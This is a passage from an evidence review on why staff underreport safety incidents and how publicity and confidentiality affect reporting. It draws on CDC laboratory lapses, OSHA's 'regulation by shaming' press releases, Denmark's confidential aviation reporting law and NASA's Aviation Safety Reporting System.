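The clearest example comes from CDC, which both runs and regulates laboratories. In 2014 a CDC laboratory contaminated a fairly mild flu virus with H5N1, a deadly bird flu, and shipped it to another laboratory. *Workers criticize CDC lab safety* (Schneider, 2015) reports that the workers did not tell the agency's leaders for six weeks. CDC had other well-publicized lapses in the same period, and outside experts surveyed and interviewed its staff that August and September.

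The CDC Advisory Committee to the Director's *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (2015) reports that a "significant percentage" of staff feared repercussions for themselves or the agency if they reported an incident, but it gives no figure. The scientists involved in the flu case worried that they had broken the select agent rules, but none mentioned a similar worry about biosafety. Kenneth Berns, who co-chaired the expert group, told Schneider that staff feared "the whole lab could get in trouble". The head of the employees' union said that people who raised safety concerns became known as troublemakers, which ended their careers at CDC.

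The same experts then visited the NIH, which also has its own laboratories, and came away with the opposite impression. According to *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director, CDC* (2015), staff at all levels were comfortable reporting incidents and had "no fear of reprisals". The NIH had also received bad press, after someone found a forgotten vial of smallpox in a freezer on its campus and the director ordered a highly publicized safety stand-down in all its laboratories.

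The contrast suggests that staff can keep reporting freely after a public embarrassment if their leaders respond well. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had survey answers at CDC, while at the NIH they relied on conversations during a visit and recommended that the agency run a survey like CDC's. Reporting a vial that a predecessor left behind is also easier than reporting a virus one has contaminated oneself.

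### Paperwork, and accidents that seem too small

Fear gets most of the attention in this literature, but practical obstacles come close behind. Of the 49 officers who saw disincentives, 25 cited the complexity and difficulty of reporting, as many as cited job loss. Three of the inspector general's 21 institutions called the process burdensome. Among the nurses, 38 percent said that a long or complicated process had mattered a great deal. When Tang and colleagues asked for the single most important reason, nurses chose this one most often, though only 14 percent did so. Scientists in an older survey also complained of "time and hassle", which Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* lists as the biggest barriers to improving laboratory safety in general.

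About 42 percent of all 872 nurses knew the reporting procedure only vaguely or not at all, and after adjustment these nurses were 56 percent more likely to have left an exposure unreported. Attending a recent safety course made no detectable difference, so the courses may not have taught people how to file a report.

Many people also decide that an accident is not worth reporting, a reason that does not fit neatly under any of the four deterrents. When Lessa and colleagues asked the 14 Brazilian animal handlers who had not reported their accidents why not, eight said that the accident was minor. One cited bureaucracy, and nobody mentioned blame or punishment, although two said only that they were unwilling. One of Vijayan's interviewees described a worker who felt a needle scratch through a glove while handling dengue virus, found no mark on the finger and told no one, although the protocol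 required a report. Such a judgment may be honest, but it leaves the safety office with no record of the near miss.

The nurses ranked this explanation last. Only 22 percent said they had stayed silent largely because they thought the risk was negligible, and about as many because they believed the patient was uninfected. Their behavior suggests that risk mattered more than they said. Among nurses whose latest exposure came from a patient with a known bloodborne infection such as HIV or hepatitis, 46 percent had left some exposure unreported during the year, compared with 65 percent of those who knew the patient had no such infection. The comparison is loose, because the unreported exposure may not have been the latest one, but it is a reason not to take lists of stated reasons too literally.

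### How much of the evidence concerns publicity

The table groups the answers by what deters staff from reporting. Figures in different rows are not comparable because each study asked different people a different question.

| Study | Blame or harm to a career | Sanctions or lost funding | Paperwork | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, 21 institutions | not separated from sanctions | 5 (punishment of any kind) | 3 | 4 (damaged reputation) |
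| Manheim, 49 officers who saw disincentives | 25 (job loss), 24 (social pressure) | 29 | 25 | no figure |
| Vijayan, 15 laboratory workers | common, no count | one mention of an investigation | common, no count | not among the reasons listed |
| Lessa and colleagues, 14 workers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tang and colleagues, 232 nurses | 45% | not on the list of reasons | 38% | not on the list of reasons |

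The last column is nearly empty. Even the four institutions that feared for their reputation may have meant their standing with CDC or other scientists, since federal law keeps select agent incident notices from the public. Manheim discusses public relations and legal liability as reasons to keep reports private, but the closest thing to data is one officer's complaint that people who do not know the field judge an incident and "never get the rest of the story". Government Executive (2016) reports that, after the lapses at CDC, outside experts wrote that morale had suffered because of "these events and the public response to them". That remark does not separate the effect of the accidents from the effect of the public response, and it does not show that low morale kept staff from reporting.

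The most direct testimony comes from two consultants, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), whose firm assessed gain-of-function research for the NIH. Such research alters viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous, and the firm needed to know how often laboratories have accidents. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, they write that many institutions "expressed reluctance to share" information about incidents because they feared what organizations beyond their control would do with it. They cite a series of articles in USA Today as an example. They add that no institution wants to be known as unsafe because it reported more than it had to. The firm had so little data on accidents and human error that it could estimate only relative risks.

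This is first-hand evidence that press coverage can make institutions less open, but Ritterson and Casagrande do not say how many institutions were reluctant, which ones, or whether any withheld reports that the law required. A university can refuse to give its files to a consultant and still report every needlestick to CDC. Ritterson and Casagrande were also promoting a national reporting system modeled on the one in aviation, and fear of the press is one of the obstacles such a system would have to remove.

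Publicity may deter staff from reporting even though the other studies do not mention it. The nurses, for example, chose their reasons from a list that left it out. Staff who expect a newspaper story to make a funder withdraw or a dean look for a culprit may also tell a researcher only about money or blame. On the other hand, few spills reach a newspaper, and the laboratory workers whom Vijayan interviewed talked about their supervisors, their colleagues and the safety department. At most, the evidence tentatively suggests that publicity makes institutions reluctant to pass information on, while laboratory staff worry mainly about the people they work with.

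### What staff say would help

Tang and colleagues gave the 232 nurses a list of eight changes and asked which would lead them to report.

| Change | Share of nurses who chose it |
|---|---|
| An explicit no-blame policy | 59% |
| An anonymous or confidential way to report | 59% |
| Assurance that a report would not affect appraisals | 57% |
| Feedback on what came of the report | 55% |
| A shorter form | 49% |
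| Someone to cover the ward meanwhile | 47% |
| Reporting at any hour | 39% |

Only 10 nurses said none of the changes would make a difference. The question combined anonymous and confidential reporting, so the answers cannot show whether nurses would trust a recipient who knew their names. The answers are also promises about future behavior, which are easy to make.

Eleven of the 21 institutions in the HHS OIG survey also asked for reporting without punishment. One suggested telling staff that their jobs were at risk only if they concealed an event. The CDC Advisory Committee to the Director similarly advised CDC that people should face consequences for failing to report an incident, not for having one. An officer in Manheim's survey said that legal penalties for not reporting make people report, but that the system must be non-punitive "for it to work". Vijayan's five aviation workers already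 work under a rule of this kind. The law requires their industry to have a just culture, a policy that protects honest mistakes but punishes recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. The law also makes it an offense not to report.

A confidential no-blame system would reduce some deterrents more than others. Confidentiality protects people from the press and from curious colleagues, and a promise not to punish protects them from sanctions, but the form would take just as long to fill in, and a technician might still think a scratch isn't worth ten minutes. Staff also have to believe the promise. One of Vijayan's interviewees said that even where management promises no blame, "we cannot be sure that no action will be taken". A supervisor who had encouraged reporting for years said that the team needed two to three years to stop seeing reports as negative. The team now files reports without a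 reminder, but still weighs up each incident first and leaves out most of the small ones.

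## The effect of publicizing workplace safety violations

The strongest evidence on how publicity affects safety comes from ordinary workplaces rather than from surveys of laboratory staff, which can record fears but cannot measure this effect. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the press releases that OSHA, the American workplace regulator, began to issue about employers with large fines. After these releases, other employers nearby broke fewer safety rules and had fewer injuries.

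OSHA mostly inspects building sites and factories, and it fines employers for the violations it finds. Before 2009 its ten regional offices decided which fines to publicize, and some publicized almost none. In May 2009 headquarters told them all to issue a press release whenever the fines from one inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three regions. About 1 percent of inspections led to fines that high. OSHA sent the releases, which described the violations, to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who ran OSHA from 2009 to 2017, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

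### How the threshold isolates the effect of publicity

Comparing the neighbors of publicized employers with all other employers would be misleading, because OSHA publicized the worst offenders, and these may cluster in places where other employers are careless too. A large fine might also frighten the neighbors even without a press release. In the ideal experiment, according to slides by Johnson (2022), OSHA would choose at random which violators to publicize. The $40,000 threshold comes close to that.

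Suppose OSHA fines a metalworks in Dallas $39,000 and one in Houston $41,000. The difference may reflect a stricter inspector or one more rule checked, so the two plants are probably about equally dangerous, and nearby workplaces see nearly the same penalty. But the policy calls for a press release only in Houston. If workplaces near the Houston plant then become safer than those near the Dallas plant, publicity is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Johnson applied it to about 1,200 inspections with fines within $10,000 of the threshold. For each inspection, he looked at what OSHA found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers.

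The method assumes that employers could not arrange to be fined just below the threshold. OSHA had not announced the threshold, and Johnson (2017), an earlier draft of the paper, found no cluster of fines just below it. Workplaces on either side had similar records and were about equally likely to have a union. Johnson also tested false thresholds of $25,000, $30,000, $55,000 and $65,000, where no effect was expected, and found none. Before 2009, fines above $40,000 led to fewer violations nearby only in the two regions that already used that threshold.

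OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. At later inspections, neighbors of workplaces just above it had on average 0.40 fewer violations than neighbors of workplaces just below. If press releases caused the whole difference, but the threshold decided only about a quarter of them, each release must have had about four times that effect:

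0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection.

Neighbors of workplaces just below the threshold averaged 2.3 violations, so this is a drop of 73 percent.

### How large the effect was

The 73 percent figure has a wide margin of error. The table uses estimates from Johnson's online appendix, with approximate 95 percent ranges calculated from his standard errors.

| Workplaces in the same sector within | Fewer violations per inspection | Approximate range | Drop |
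|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.68 | 0.4 to 2.9 | 73% |
| 10 km | 0.84 | 0.04 to 1.6 | 37% |
| 25 km | 0.81 | 0.3 to 1.4 | 37% |
| 50 km | 0.66 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 30% |

The range for 5 kilometers runs from a drop of about a fifth to a drop larger than the number of violations these workplaces had to begin with, so it is safer to conclude that the effect was real and probably large than to rely on the exact figure. The drop included the violations that OSHA rated most dangerous. In the 2017 draft, workplaces in other sectors did not change, as one would expect if managers learned of the releases from their own trade press or paid attention only to news about businesses like theirs.

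Johnson also estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. He explained the calculation in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). In the three years after a typical release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometers, and these find 30 percent fewer violations. An earlier study found that inspecting a workplace reduces its later violations by up to 48 percent. Each nearby workplace therefore improves about 30/48 as much as if OSHA had inspected it, and 311 × 30/48 is about 194, close to Johnson's estimate of 210.

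This comparison counts only an inspection's effect on the workplace inspected. Fines may also deter neighboring workplaces without a press release, as a study that Johnson cites found for environmental inspections. If so, the figure of 210 is too high. OSHA also has to inspect an employer and find serious violations before it has anything to publicize.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many variables affect safety to attribute improvements to a press release, and that any effect would be short-lived. The threshold design largely addresses the first objection, because other influences should be much the same on both sides of the threshold. The estimated effect also shows little sign of fading over three years. Foulke was right, though, that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a small fine escaped publicity.

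*Former OSHA official publishes safety citations on his own* (Fabris, 2017) reported that OSHA stopped issuing such releases early in the first Trump administration. The releases stopped again in January 2025, according to *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (Humber, 2025), but by 2026 OSHA's *News Releases* page again named employers it had cited.

### Whether injuries really fell

Violations are only a proxy for danger, so Johnson also counted the inspections that OSHA opened because a worker had died or an accident had put three or more in hospital. In the 2017 draft, groups of neighbors just above the threshold had 0.13 fewer of these inspections over three years than groups just below, which averaged 0.26. Such accidents are rare, and the result is only just statistically significant. Its size is also hard to believe, because dividing the difference by the chance of a press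 release, as for violations, would mean that one release prevented about 0.65 accident inspections where only about 0.26 were expected.

Underreporting could produce the same pattern. OSHA usually learns of these accidents from employers, and an employer who has just read about a neighbor's violations has more reason not to report an accident. The draft does not discuss this possibility. It does show that OSHA carried out as many planned inspections above the threshold as below, which rules out a change in OSHA's general activity but not a change in what employers reported.

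Concealment probably does not explain much of the result, because a death or a triple hospitalization is hard to hide. Violations also fell when Johnson looked only at inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, which do not depend on anyone's report. His measure is also better than employers' own injury records, which are incomplete. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports that the Labor Department's inspector general found that OSHA was missing injury data from employers. But the study cannot show whether publicity made people report fewer cuts, falls or near misses, which are the events most like a laboratory needlestick.

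### Why employers responded

Johnson argues that employers improved safety to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Workers who read that their plant is dangerous can quit, ask for higher pay or demand repairs. They can press those demands harder where there is a strong union in the area. Even an employer without a union may improve conditions to keep one out.

He tested this on workplaces within 10 kilometers by comparing places with strong and weak unions. In counties with more unionized workplaces, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection, while in the other counties it had no effect. A similar difference appeared between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) says that injuries followed the same pattern, but the estimates, though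 they lean that way, are too imprecise to establish a difference. Places with strong unions also have different politics and industries, so unions may not be the whole reason.

Employers might instead have been learning what OSHA was looking for. If so, they should mainly have fixed the kinds of violations named in the press release. Named and unnamed kinds both fell by 0.22 per inspection. Because the named kinds were less common to begin with, this was a drop of about 25 percent for them and 15 percent for the others. Some learning is therefore possible, but it cannot easily explain why there was no effect where unions were weak.

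Customers can react too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized its violations. It also quotes Johnson as saying company lawyers told a former OSHA director that their clients feared the press releases more than the fines.

### Applying the result to laboratories

OSHA publicized what its own inspectors found. An employer who wanted to stay out of the newspaper had to remove hazards before an inspector arrived, and gained little by discouraging staff from writing down their mistakes. In the reporting model given earlier, publicity increased the harm a violation did to the employer but left *R*, the downside of a voluntary report, mostly unchanged. By contrast, a laboratory could avoid a newspaper story based on its own incident report by not writing the report.

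Even at OSHA, publicity and reporting were not completely separate. Among inspections with fines near the threshold, about 6 percent followed a death or multiple hospitalizations, so an employer's report could lead to a press release. Another 28 percent followed complaints from workers or the public, and the prospect of publicity may have given angry workers a reason to complain.

The result therefore supports publicizing serious inspection findings at laboratories more than it supports publishing incident reports. Inspectors can see poor ventilation, missing training records and unapproved work, but they can't detect a past needlestick unless someone recorded it. OSHA and its state counterparts visit less than 1 percent of workplaces in a year, while CDC visited select agent laboratories far more often.

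It is also unclear who would put pressure on laboratories in place of a union. Laboratory workers who fear for their jobs, like some of those Vijayan interviewed, may have as little leverage as workers in the places where OSHA's press releases had no effect. Funders or neighbors might apply the pressure instead, but Johnson's study did not test that.

### Publishing what institutions report about themselves

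Health care is a closer parallel, because hospitals and nursing homes often supply the figures that governments publish about them. Health care research has no comparison as clean as Johnson's, but it gives reason to doubt that his result extends to self-reported incidents.

American nursing homes must record residents' serious falls, and the government website Care Compare publishes each home's fall rate based on those records. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), compared the records with hospital bills. It found that homes had left out 43 percent of the falls that led to major injury and hospitalization in the year to June 2023. Slides published by LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for nursing home residents, put the total number of such falls at 42,864. The homes with the lowest published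 fall rates were the least likely to have reported their falls, so a family using the website to find a safe home could easily choose one that kept poor records.

This does not prove that publicity caused the omissions. The inspector general did not compare reporting before and after publication, and some homes may be careless with forms. Low rates and poor reporting also go together partly because leaving out falls lowers the rate. But the records were still incomplete after publication, even though these injuries led to hospital bills and were far easier to trace than a laboratory near miss.

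Publicity seems to have had less effect on hospital infections. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a study of 137 hospitals in 35 states that found no improvement in infection prevention or infection rates where state law required public reporting. *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units* describes "immense pressure" on hospitals to underreport under such laws, but also found no significant link between mandatory reporting and lower rates of bloodstream infection. If hospitals had been hiding many infections, the reported rates should have fallen. Publicity may have done little, or better detection may have offset some concealment.

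In a survey covered by California Healthline's *Most Hospitals Do Not Support Mandated Medical Error Reporting Systems*, more than two-thirds of hospital executives said that a mandatory system without confidentiality discouraged staff from reporting errors even inside the hospital. Relias Media's *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals* reports that executives in states with confidential systems said they were more likely to report certain incidents. These are the opinions of executives, who have an obvious interest in keeping errors private.

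Compulsory reporting seems to do less damage when the results are not made public. Germany made infection reporting compulsory for neonatal intensive care units, but only the head of each department received its figures. The units that had not volunteered earlier detected infections about as accurately as those that had, and reduced them as much, according to *The step from a voluntary to a mandatory national nosocomial infection surveillance system*.

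Massachusetts hospitals had to report major incidents to two agencies, one with public files and one bound to strict confidentiality, which allows something close to a direct comparison. *Holding Hospitals Accountable for Improved Patient Safety* (2008) found that confidential reports rose from 223 in the 2003 fiscal year to 544 the next, after the confidential agency wrote to hospitals about their failure to comply. The agency had offered confidentiality since 1986, so confidentiality alone had not been enough to make hospitals comply, and even after the letter only about two-thirds of them reported. The study did not count the public reports, and it is unknown whether hospitals sent their more embarrassing incidents only to the confidential agency. Denmark offers a more direct test, because it opened its aviation incident reports to the press and later made them confidential.

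## Denmark: incident reports opened to the press, then made confidential

In 1997 Danish freedom-of-information law forced the country's Civil Aviation Administration to release the contents of incident reports that pilots had filed voluntarily. Both the administration and the airlines used these reports. In 1998 the administration received half as many reports as in 1996. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the administration's directors, adds that aircraft operators criticized the administration and that the accident investigation board stopped giving it supplementary information. In 2001 parliament made the reports confidential.

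The administration began talks with the transport ministry about a new system in 1998. In 2000, the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association described on prime-time television what kept controllers from reporting. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international industry and government group, the interview led a parliamentary committee to ask the controllers to explain their case. Parliament then voted unanimously to make the reports confidential.

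### What the law changed

Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, describes three changes that took effect in August 2001. Reporting became compulsory, it became illegal for the authorities to disclose a report, and prosecutors could no longer use a report against the person who had filed it. Until then, pilots had no guarantee that their reports would not reach the press or be used to prosecute them.

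SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that at Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, incident investigators know who sent a report but may tell managers only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubtful competence. Anyone who breaches this confidentiality commits an offense. People who report within 72 hours have immunity, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence, drink or drugs. An employer can still retrain controllers or take them off duty for safety reasons, but not as punishment. The exceptions probably affect few people. The psychologist James Reason writes in a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide that aviation organizations judge only about 10 percent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable.

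These rules also make silence riskier. Suppose a controller lets two aircraft get too close. The pilot has to report it, and the controller gets immunity only by reporting it too. A controller who says nothing risks a fine for the silence and prosecution for the mistake. In the earlier reporting model, the law reduced the burden of reporting, *R*, but also raised the chance of being found out, *q*, and made the consequences, *C*, worse.

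The public lost access to individual reports but still received an anonymized summary every year. Until 2003 the summary consisted mainly of statistics, and from 2004 the administration added analysis and an account of what it had done in response. Outsiders could therefore learn which hazards were common but could no longer check how the administration had handled a particular event.

### How many more reports came in

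By July 2003 pilots were filing over 75 percent more reports than under the old system. The administration received 3,617 reports in 2002, of which about 69 percent came from flight operations and 24 percent from air traffic control. The rest concerned technical faults and airports.

The 75 percent figure is hard to interpret because Denmark did not name the baseline year. If reports that year were still at half their 1996 level, the law reversed most of the fall caused by disclosure, but pilots were still filing only about 88 percent as many reports as in 1996 (0.5 × 1.75), even though reporting was now compulsory. If the baseline was 1996 itself, they were filing 75 percent more than in that year and three and a half times as many as in 1998 (1.75 ÷ 0.5). Both calculations assume that pilots' reports had fallen as much as the total.

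Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. But the new rules required them to report many kinds of event, including equipment failures and small departures from procedure. A fairer comparison counts only losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Reports of these rose roughly threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. If the true number of such events was about the same in both years, controllers had previously left at least three in five unreported. Paul Wilson of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, told FlightGlobal his impression was that, in general, probably more than ten incidents went unreported for every one a controller reported.

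Reporting stayed at the higher level after the first campaign, but did not increase much more as people got used to the system. By late March 2007 the administration had received 20,722 reports under the new law, an average of about 3,700 a year.

### Runway incursions

The closest Danish measure of a safety outcome is the number of runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The early reports included many events that could have led to an incursion. In autumn 2002 the administration ran a campaign aimed at flying clubs, training schools, operators and air traffic staff. Its analysis traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights.

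| Year | Reported runway incursions in Danish private aviation |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

Christensen describes these figures as a gradual improvement. The number fell by 83 percent from 2003 to 2006, but by 61 percent from 2002 to 2006. The jump in 2003 probably came from the campaign, which would have taught private pilots to recognize and report incursions.

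The later fall could mean fewer incursions or fewer reports. Total reports to the administration held steady, which suggests that people had not generally lost interest in reporting, but private pilots may have behaved differently from airline crews. At airports with a control tower, controllers must also report any incursion they see, so a pilot could not easily hide one. But the figures are not adjusted for changes in the number of flights, and an unusually bad year at one airport would probably have been followed by better ones anyway. The evidence that confidentiality made flying safer is therefore limited to a plausible account in which the reports led the administration to a real hazard and the campaign reduced it.

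### Publicity or prosecution

The 2001 law made reporting compulsory, gave immunity to those who reported and made their reports confidential, all at the same time, so the rise in reports cannot show how much each change contributed. Naviair also set up an investigation department with six investigators and regularly briefed controllers on what it had learned from their reports. No comparable country served as a control, and all the figures come from the administration and Naviair, which both had reason to present the new system as a success.

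The 1997 disclosure is a cleaner test of publicity. Prosecutors could use pilots' reports both before and after it, and reporting was still voluntary, so press access seems to have been the main change. The fall in reports fits the complaints from operators and the withdrawal of the accident board. It also fits the reluctance of American laboratories to share incident data with consultants, since sharing was voluntary in both cases. But Christensen gives only the ratio between two years, not the underlying numbers, and some of the fall may have been chance. Publicity may also have reduced reporting partly by making pilots fear prosecution, because police can read a report in a newspaper.

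Fear of prosecution can reduce reporting even where reports stay confidential. In 2000 the Dutch authorities prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a 1998 runway incursion at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. According to FlightGlobal, the Dutch air traffic agency later said that controllers had halved their reporting. FlightGlobal's account does not mention any release of reports to the press. A Eurocontrol official had seen no such fall across Europe, so a general decline in reporting is an unlikely explanation. However, the figure came from the controllers' employer, and publicity from the trial may also have discouraged reporting.

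*What is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), a master's thesis based on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, also links harsher use of criminal law to less willingness to report. Houtman had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before moving to air traffic control. He found that pilots and controllers often spoke to the police without a lawyer and incriminated themselves, then stopped talking openly once they understood the risk. He thought one article of the Dutch aviation act was so broad that it could apply to almost any behavior in aviation. The evidence is qualitative, but it helps explain why a single prosecution might frighten people who had no part in the incident.

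Hudson, in *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament, recommended the Danish approach. He found no evidence that the threat of criminal proceedings made aviation professionals more careful, and thought it might even distract them by making them focus on whatever seemed likely to get them into trouble. He preferred confidential to anonymous reports because investigators can ask the sender follow-up questions. He also wanted a separate body, as in the American aviation system, to collect the reports instead of the Dutch inspectorate.

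*EATM Safety Data Reporting*, a review of European air traffic control, treats public access to names and details and fear of prosecution as separate legal obstacles to reporting. Prosecution was probably the larger obstacle for individual controllers. SKYbrary, drawing on an account by Naviair's head of incident investigation, attributes Danish controllers' earlier silence to fear of sanctions and does not mention the press. But at briefings on the new law, controllers raised confidentiality as well as punishment, and Naviair assured them that the media would have no access. In New Zealand, people who file compulsory reports can ask the aviation authority to remove identifying details, but they rarely do. The authority thinks many still hesitate to report because New Zealand law makes carelessness an offense.

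Fear may be only part of the explanation. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, followed an unnamed organization for two years as it moved incident reports from line managers to confidential safety staff who were fellow operators. Reports increased, but staff said in interviews that this was mainly because they felt they could make a difference. Under the old system, they had readily confessed to mistakes because a quick admission ended the matter. One said, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and added that the line manager had encouraged this.

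After the change, investigators focused more on working conditions and less on what the operator should have done. Dekker and Laursen do not say how many reports the organization received, and they worked closely with the new safety staff, so they were not detached observers. Their findings suggest that the Danish report counts may miss an important benefit, because people may learn more from a confidential report that explains why a mistake happened than from several short admissions of error.

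### Pilots who still do not report

Much of Denmark's approach is now part of European law, but legal protection has not ended underreporting. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compares a survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, where the law requires airlines to have a just culture, with an earlier survey of pilots in Australia.

| | Europe | Australia |
|---|---|---|
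| Trusted their airline's just culture | 84% | 57% |
| Had failed to report, or had underreported, safety information | 33% | 53% |

The study concludes that the law's effect is unknown, even though one would expect such a gap between the two groups if legal protection worked. Airlines and pilots in the two regions differ in other ways, and each group described its own behavior. The figures also count pilots rather than incidents, so a pilot who left out one minor event counts the same as one who hardly ever reported anything.

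The European figures also show that trust alone does not ensure that pilots report. All but 16 percent of the pilots said they trusted their airline's just culture. Even if that 16 percent all underreported, another 17 percent of the sample, about half of those who admitted to underreporting, must have done so despite their trust. Some of them may have thought an event too small to report or the form too long, as many nurses and laboratory workers do. *Australian Flight Crews’ Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies*, the original survey of 270 pilots, found that the main reason in Australia was fear of reprisal from the employer, which a ban on press access would not address.

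### European law today

A 2003 European directive required all member states to set up compulsory, confidential and non-punitive reporting. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) replaced it in November 2015. The regulation requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report significant risks, normally within 72 hours. States and employers may use the reports only to maintain or improve safety. Employers may not penalize staff for what they report, except for willful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

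The protection against prosecution is weaker than in Denmark. States must not start proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn of only through a report, but national criminal law still applies. A prosecutor in a country with a very broad aviation offense may therefore still be able to bring charges. States may offer stronger protection if they wish.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) found that the number of reports entering the central European database each year rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. The regulation had extended reporting duties to more organizations, so the rise does not measure greater willingness to report. Some organizations still had no voluntary system, and the Commission noted difficulties in putting just culture into practice. *EU extends mandatory incident reporting*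 (Cyviation, 2026) describes a new regulation that adds drone operations and information security to the list of events that people must report.

In January 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (2024) that neither the public nor the media has a right to information from aviation incident reports in any form. The Dutch broadcaster RTL had asked for incident reports on Ukrainian airspace in 2014, the year a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 there, and the ministry refused to release them. The court reasoned that confidentiality maintains the trust of people who report, and that journalists remain free to use other sources. States must still publish an anonymized safety review at least once a year, and investigators must publish their final reports on accidents and serious incidents.

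Under the ruling, states may publish anonymized reports of individual events, but nobody outside government has a right to demand them. The ruling therefore protects more than the people who report. RTL wanted to find out what the Dutch authorities had known about the disaster, and reports with the names removed could have partly answered that while still protecting pilots and controllers.

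## How the US Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they flew through cloud toward Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

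The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect such reports and share them quickly. But it also fines pilots and suspends their licenses, so a pilot who reported a mistake would have been confessing to the agency that could punish them. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by a pilots' association, quotes the FAA's view that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976, with FAA money and NASA staff.

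### What happens to a report

A first officer might set the wrong altitude and descend 700 feet below the one the controller assigned, with no other aircraft near and nobody hurt. The first officer can report the mistake on a NASA form or through the airline's own reporting program, which can pass the report on to NASA. The NASA form has a strip for the sender's name and telephone number.

Specialists from every branch of aviation screen the reports, looking first for urgent hazards. If a confusing chart misled the first officer, NASA can send an alert to the office responsible for it, but cannot order anyone to change the chart. NASA issued 36 alerts in February 2026, including 13 about airports and eight about air traffic control.

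An analyst who needs more detail can telephone the first officer. This "callback" would be impossible with an anonymous report, but it often fails. NASA also handles confidential reports from railways, where only 50 to 60 percent of callbacks get a response, according to *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024). NASA telephones twice and then writes a letter. Some workers apparently distrust the call, and others do not answer unknown numbers.

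The analysts then combine reports of the same event, remove details that would identify the sender, and code the event by type. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the first officer as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip, so from then on the report is anonymous even to NASA.

The first officer's account may then go into a public database that goes back to 1988. Anyone can read how a pilot came to set the wrong altitude without learning who the pilot was. American practice is more open in this respect than European law. NASA also reprints accounts in a monthly newsletter, which typically gets over 1.5 million reads a year. The accounts contain only what people chose to report, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify them.

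### What the immunity covers

Pilots get two kinds of protection. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using an ASRS report in an enforcement action against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as a controller, it may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it waives the penalty. Rotor & Wing International quotes this promise from an earlier edition of the FAA's guidance: "neither a civil penalty nor certificate suspension will be imposed".

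The current terms are in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular. The waiver applies only if all four of these conditions are met:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offense, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules for an event in the previous five years.
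4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

The returned strip proves that the last condition was met. Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

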